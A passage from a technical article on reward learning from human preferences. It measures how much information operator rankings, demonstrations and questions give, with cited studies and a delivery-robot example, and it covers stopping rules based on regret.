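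The designer has to start from a prior that gives some probability to weights of exactly zero. If every combination of relevant features is equally likely, including none and all 20, then exactly three features matter in 1,140 of about a million combinations, and learning that exactly three matter provides 9.8 bits of information. Under the earlier spike-and-slab prior, where each feature matters with probability 0.15, the chance of exactly three is 24 per cent, and the same answer provides 2.0 bits. Finding out which three would take another 10.2 bits under either prior.

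Ties cause the same problem. If the operator calls routes A and B equally good, then w₁ = w₂ + w₃ + ½w₄. This shrinks the weight set to a slice with no volume, but the weight on speed could be anything from 18 to 50 per cent.

### What the next answer adds

Suppose the operator has ranked the four attributes and the designer can ask one more question. We compare four candidate questions below, assuming that all the remaining weight vectors are equally likely and that the operator answers correctly.

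| Question | Chance of "yes" | Average bits | A is better after "yes" | A is better after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is energy worth at least twice as much as smoothness? | 57% | 0.99 | 55% | 54% |
| Is speed worth at least half as much as clearance? | 60% | 0.97 | 26% | 98% |
| Does clearance carry at least half of the total weight? | 50% | 1.00 | 100% | 9% |
| Do you prefer A to B? | 55% | 0.99 | 100% | 0% |

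All four carry about one bit, but the first is almost useless for choosing a route. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) criticises the usual method of choosing questions, which picks the one with the largest expected information gain about the weights, because it can ask about differences that never affect behaviour. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) still uses this method, choosing its questions by information gain about the parameters of a reward model.

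Grades of importance add information to a plain ranking. The operator's earlier answer ("much", "slightly" and "clearly" more important) ranks three gaps between weights. This narrows the ranked weight set to a quarter of its size, a gain of 2 bits, and removes 26 per cent of the variance that the ranking left. Ranking all four gaps, counting the smoothness weight as the last one, adds between 2.9 bits, if the gaps shrink down the list, and 6.7 bits, if they grow.

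Vetschera, Sarabando and Dias (2014) tested ranked gaps by simulation in *Levels of incomplete information in group decision models*. Each member of a group gave exact values for the options, a ranking of the options and of the gaps between neighbouring options, or only a ranking of the options. The answers are about options rather than attributes, so the results don't carry over directly to weights. The table shows how many options, on average, could still be the group's best when all members counted equally.

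| Members | Options | Exact values | Ranked gaps | Ranking only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.84 | 2.62 |
| 3 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.73 | 4.19 |
| 9 | 5 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.48 |
| 9 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.81 | 4.56 |

Ranking the gaps works almost as well here as giving exact values, especially with 20 options, where there are 19 gaps to rank. Vetschera and colleagues also counted how often removing one option reversed the average ranks of two others, and by this measure ranking the gaps hardly helps. With three members and five options, a reversal happened in 4 per cent of possible cases with exact values, 30 per cent with ranked gaps and 34 per cent with rankings of the options alone.

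The gain also depends on what else is unknown. When the members' weights could take any values, nine members and 20 options left 14.1 possible winners with exact values, 14.2 with ranked gaps and 15.7 with rankings. Asking members for more detail about the options therefore achieves little until somebody has set the members' weights.

The leading option's share of the weight set also does not measure how much information people have given. In an example from *Group Decision Making with Incomplete Information*, five students evaluated 20 Portuguese cities as sites for a workshop. With the students' exact attribute weights, Lisbon was the best choice for 91.9 per cent of the ways of weighting the students. With only their rankings of the attributes, that share rose to 95.3 per cent. Presumably some students' exact weights favoured another city more than most weights in the same order would.

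### What a demonstration adds

Lee and colleagues also apply the volume measure to demonstrations, judging each by how much of the sphere of weights remains consistent with it. In their mud example, the only features are mud and steps, so the sphere is a circle. If a robot takes the two-step detour and wastes no other steps, 7 per cent of the circle remains. If it then walks through a patch that it could have avoided with a four-step detour, crossing mud is no worse than taking four extra steps, and slightly less than half of that 7 per cent remains.

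The second demonstration is informative only if the person thinks of the detour. Standard inverse reinforcement learning compares a demonstration with routes that take one different action and then continue optimally, which may not include the detour a person would expect. Lee and colleagues instead sample weights that the person might still believe are correct and compare the demonstration with the best route for each. Choosing demonstrations this way improved people's predictions of the robot's behaviour on difficult tests but worsened them on easy ones.

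Volume is also hard to estimate. In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2019) tested an earlier method by Cakmak and Lopes on 20 grid worlds with eight features. The method scatters random points over the possible weights and chooses the demonstrations that exclude the most points. They ran it until no further demonstration reduced the estimated volume.

| Method | Demonstrated actions | Wrong actions afterwards | Time |
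|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 100,000 points | 5.2 | 31.4% | 9 minutes |
| Volume, 10 million points | 8.5 | 18.6% | 2.9 hours |
| Set cover | 17.2 | 0.7% | 1 second |

The volume method stopped too early because it ran out of sample points. For example, the signs and ranking of eight features leave one part in 10.3 million of the volume, so a sample of 10 million points would have about one point left. Ties add to the problem because demonstrating two equally good actions in the same state immediately reduces the volume to zero.

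Brown and Niekum's own method uses constraints rather than volume. It lists the linear constraints that define which weights make the teacher's policy optimal, removes the redundant ones, and picks demonstrations until they imply all the constraints that remain. The method needs a teacher who already knows the reward, so a designer who is still trying to learn it can't use the method to choose questions. Still, the method shows that a small remaining volume doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

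### Narrowing for a purpose

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how informative a set of answers is for the designer's purpose. They choose the output with the smallest worst-case loss over all rewards consistent with the answers, and call that loss the answers' uninformativeness. In their example, a learner has six pieces of feedback from a simulated person, Alice, and must estimate how much she prefers one driving policy to another. Any difference from −0.62 to 1.02 is consistent with the feedback. The safest estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82 (the true difference was 0.39). An estimate based on an arbitrary reward that fits the feedback could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

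The same calculation for the delivery robot gives a different figure for each purpose.

| Purpose | Signs only | Signs and ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the weights (distance from the true vector) | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| Estimating A's lead over B | 0.40 | 0.275 |
| Choosing one route (regret) | 0.40 | 0.15 |

For any number of attributes, the ranking halves the worst-case error in the weights. It reduces the error in A's lead by only 31 per cent but the regret by 62 per cent.

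Narrowing the set of weights can still raise the average loss. With the signs alone, the designer would choose B and lose 0.020 on average compared with the best route. After the ranking, they would choose A and lose 0.025. The chance that two weight vectors drawn at random favour the same route also falls, from 55 to 50 per cent, because the ranking excludes most of the weights for which B was clearly best and leaves a more evenly divided set. The expected loss can't rise when averaged over all the rankings the operator might have given, but a particular ranking can leave the designer with a harder choice.

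### What importance answers leave untouched

All these measures assume that the list of features and the form of the reward are correct. If the operator also dislikes the robot passing an open meeting room, and the designer has no feature for that, the variance can fall to zero around the wrong reward. The same can happen if the reward leaves out an interaction between features, as in the earlier case where smoothness matters only near people.

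A less obvious gap is that the operator's ranking doesn't show whether scores are curved. Suppose the first half-metre of clearance is worth much more than the last, so that the true score is the square root of the one in the table. B's clearance then scores 0.77 instead of 0.6, while A's stays at 1. The operator would rank the swings as before, because the worst and best levels haven't changed, but A now wins on 21 per cent of the ranked weight set, down from 55 per cent. For this decision, asking what a middling level of clearance is worth could matter more than asking another question about importance.

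Some differences between reward functions are harmless because they don't change how policies are ranked. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions rank all policies the same way exactly when three kinds of change, alone or combined, turn one into the other.

- Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
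- Potential shaping gives each state s a potential Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. A robot might gain a bonus for approaching the lifts and lose it again on moving away. Over a whole trip these terms cancel, apart from one that depends only on where the robot starts.
- Redistribution changes the rewards for the possible outcomes of an action but not their average. If a door leads to either of two corridors with equal probability, adding 1 to the reward for one and subtracting 1 from the other makes no difference.

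No comparison of policies can reveal these differences, and the robot doesn't need information about them while its surroundings stay the same. They can matter later, for example if the odds at the door change and the two outcomes no longer cancel. Shaping likewise depends on the discount factor.

Ordinary distance between rewards is therefore a poor measure of how much remains to be learned. As Skalse and Abate point out, a reward and a large multiple of it are far apart but order all policies identically, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together but order them in opposite ways. Fixing the length of the weight vector removes this problem but does not account for the other two kinds of change.

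### When to stop asking

The purpose of learning a reward function is usually to act well, so a stopping rule should depend on regret. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) presents such a rule for demonstrations, and it works for any answers that lead to a posterior over reward functions.

1. Draw many reward functions from the posterior.
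2. For each, calculate the regret of the robot's current policy and divide it by the gap between the best policy and a random one. This makes the result a share that doesn't depend on the reward's unit.
3. Sort the results and find the 95th percentile. To allow for sampling error, use a slightly higher position, about the 962nd of 1,000 draws instead of the 950th.
4. Stop if this figure is below a threshold, such as 0.3.

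They compared their rule with stopping when the policy no longer changed and with stopping when the policy matched some held-out demonstrations. Across four simulated tasks, their rule was more accurate than the first alternative at judging whether the robot had learned enough. It was about as accurate as the second but needed fewer demonstrations. A policy can stop changing just because several demonstrations in a row contain the same information.

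Eleven people then taught a robot in two of the tasks. With a threshold of 0.3, the rule stopped after they had demonstrated 22 per cent of the states in one task and 25 per cent in the other, compared with 45 to 69 per cent for the alternatives. The participants' ratings of the final policies did not differ significantly. An older theoretical guarantee from Abbeel and Ng would require about 180,000 demonstrations in a grid world for the same threshold.

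The delivery robot example shows how such a rule would work with importance answers. After the ranking, the 95th percentile of A's regret is 0.10 on the 0-to-1 value scale, and its maximum is 0.15. If the operator would accept a loss of at most 0.05, the designer should ask whether clearance carries at least half of the total weight. If the answer is yes, A has no regret, and if it is no, B's regret is at most 0.033. The designer can stop in either case, although the top weight is still uncertain by at least 25 percentage points.

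Ellis and colleagues instead choose the question expected to most increase agreement between pairs of weight vectors drawn from the posterior. Agreement measures how similar the behaviour produced by two vectors is, for example whether they rank a set of routes in the same order. Once every pair agrees, further questions are pointless. The researchers tested the method with simulated people. In one task, the answers concerned one model of robot arm and the learned reward had to work on another. The method learned more there from the same number of questions than information gain did, because it measured agreement on the second arm's behaviour.

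The two rules can conflict. If the operator says that clearance carries less than half of the weight, two random draws still disagree about the best route 17 per cent of the time, but those disagreements involve a loss of at most 0.033. A designer who requires full agreement would keep asking questions, while one who uses regret would stop. Regret is the better rule when the options are known. If the robot is about to move to a new building, the old regret bound no longer holds, and it is safer to require agreement on the kinds of routes the robot will find there.
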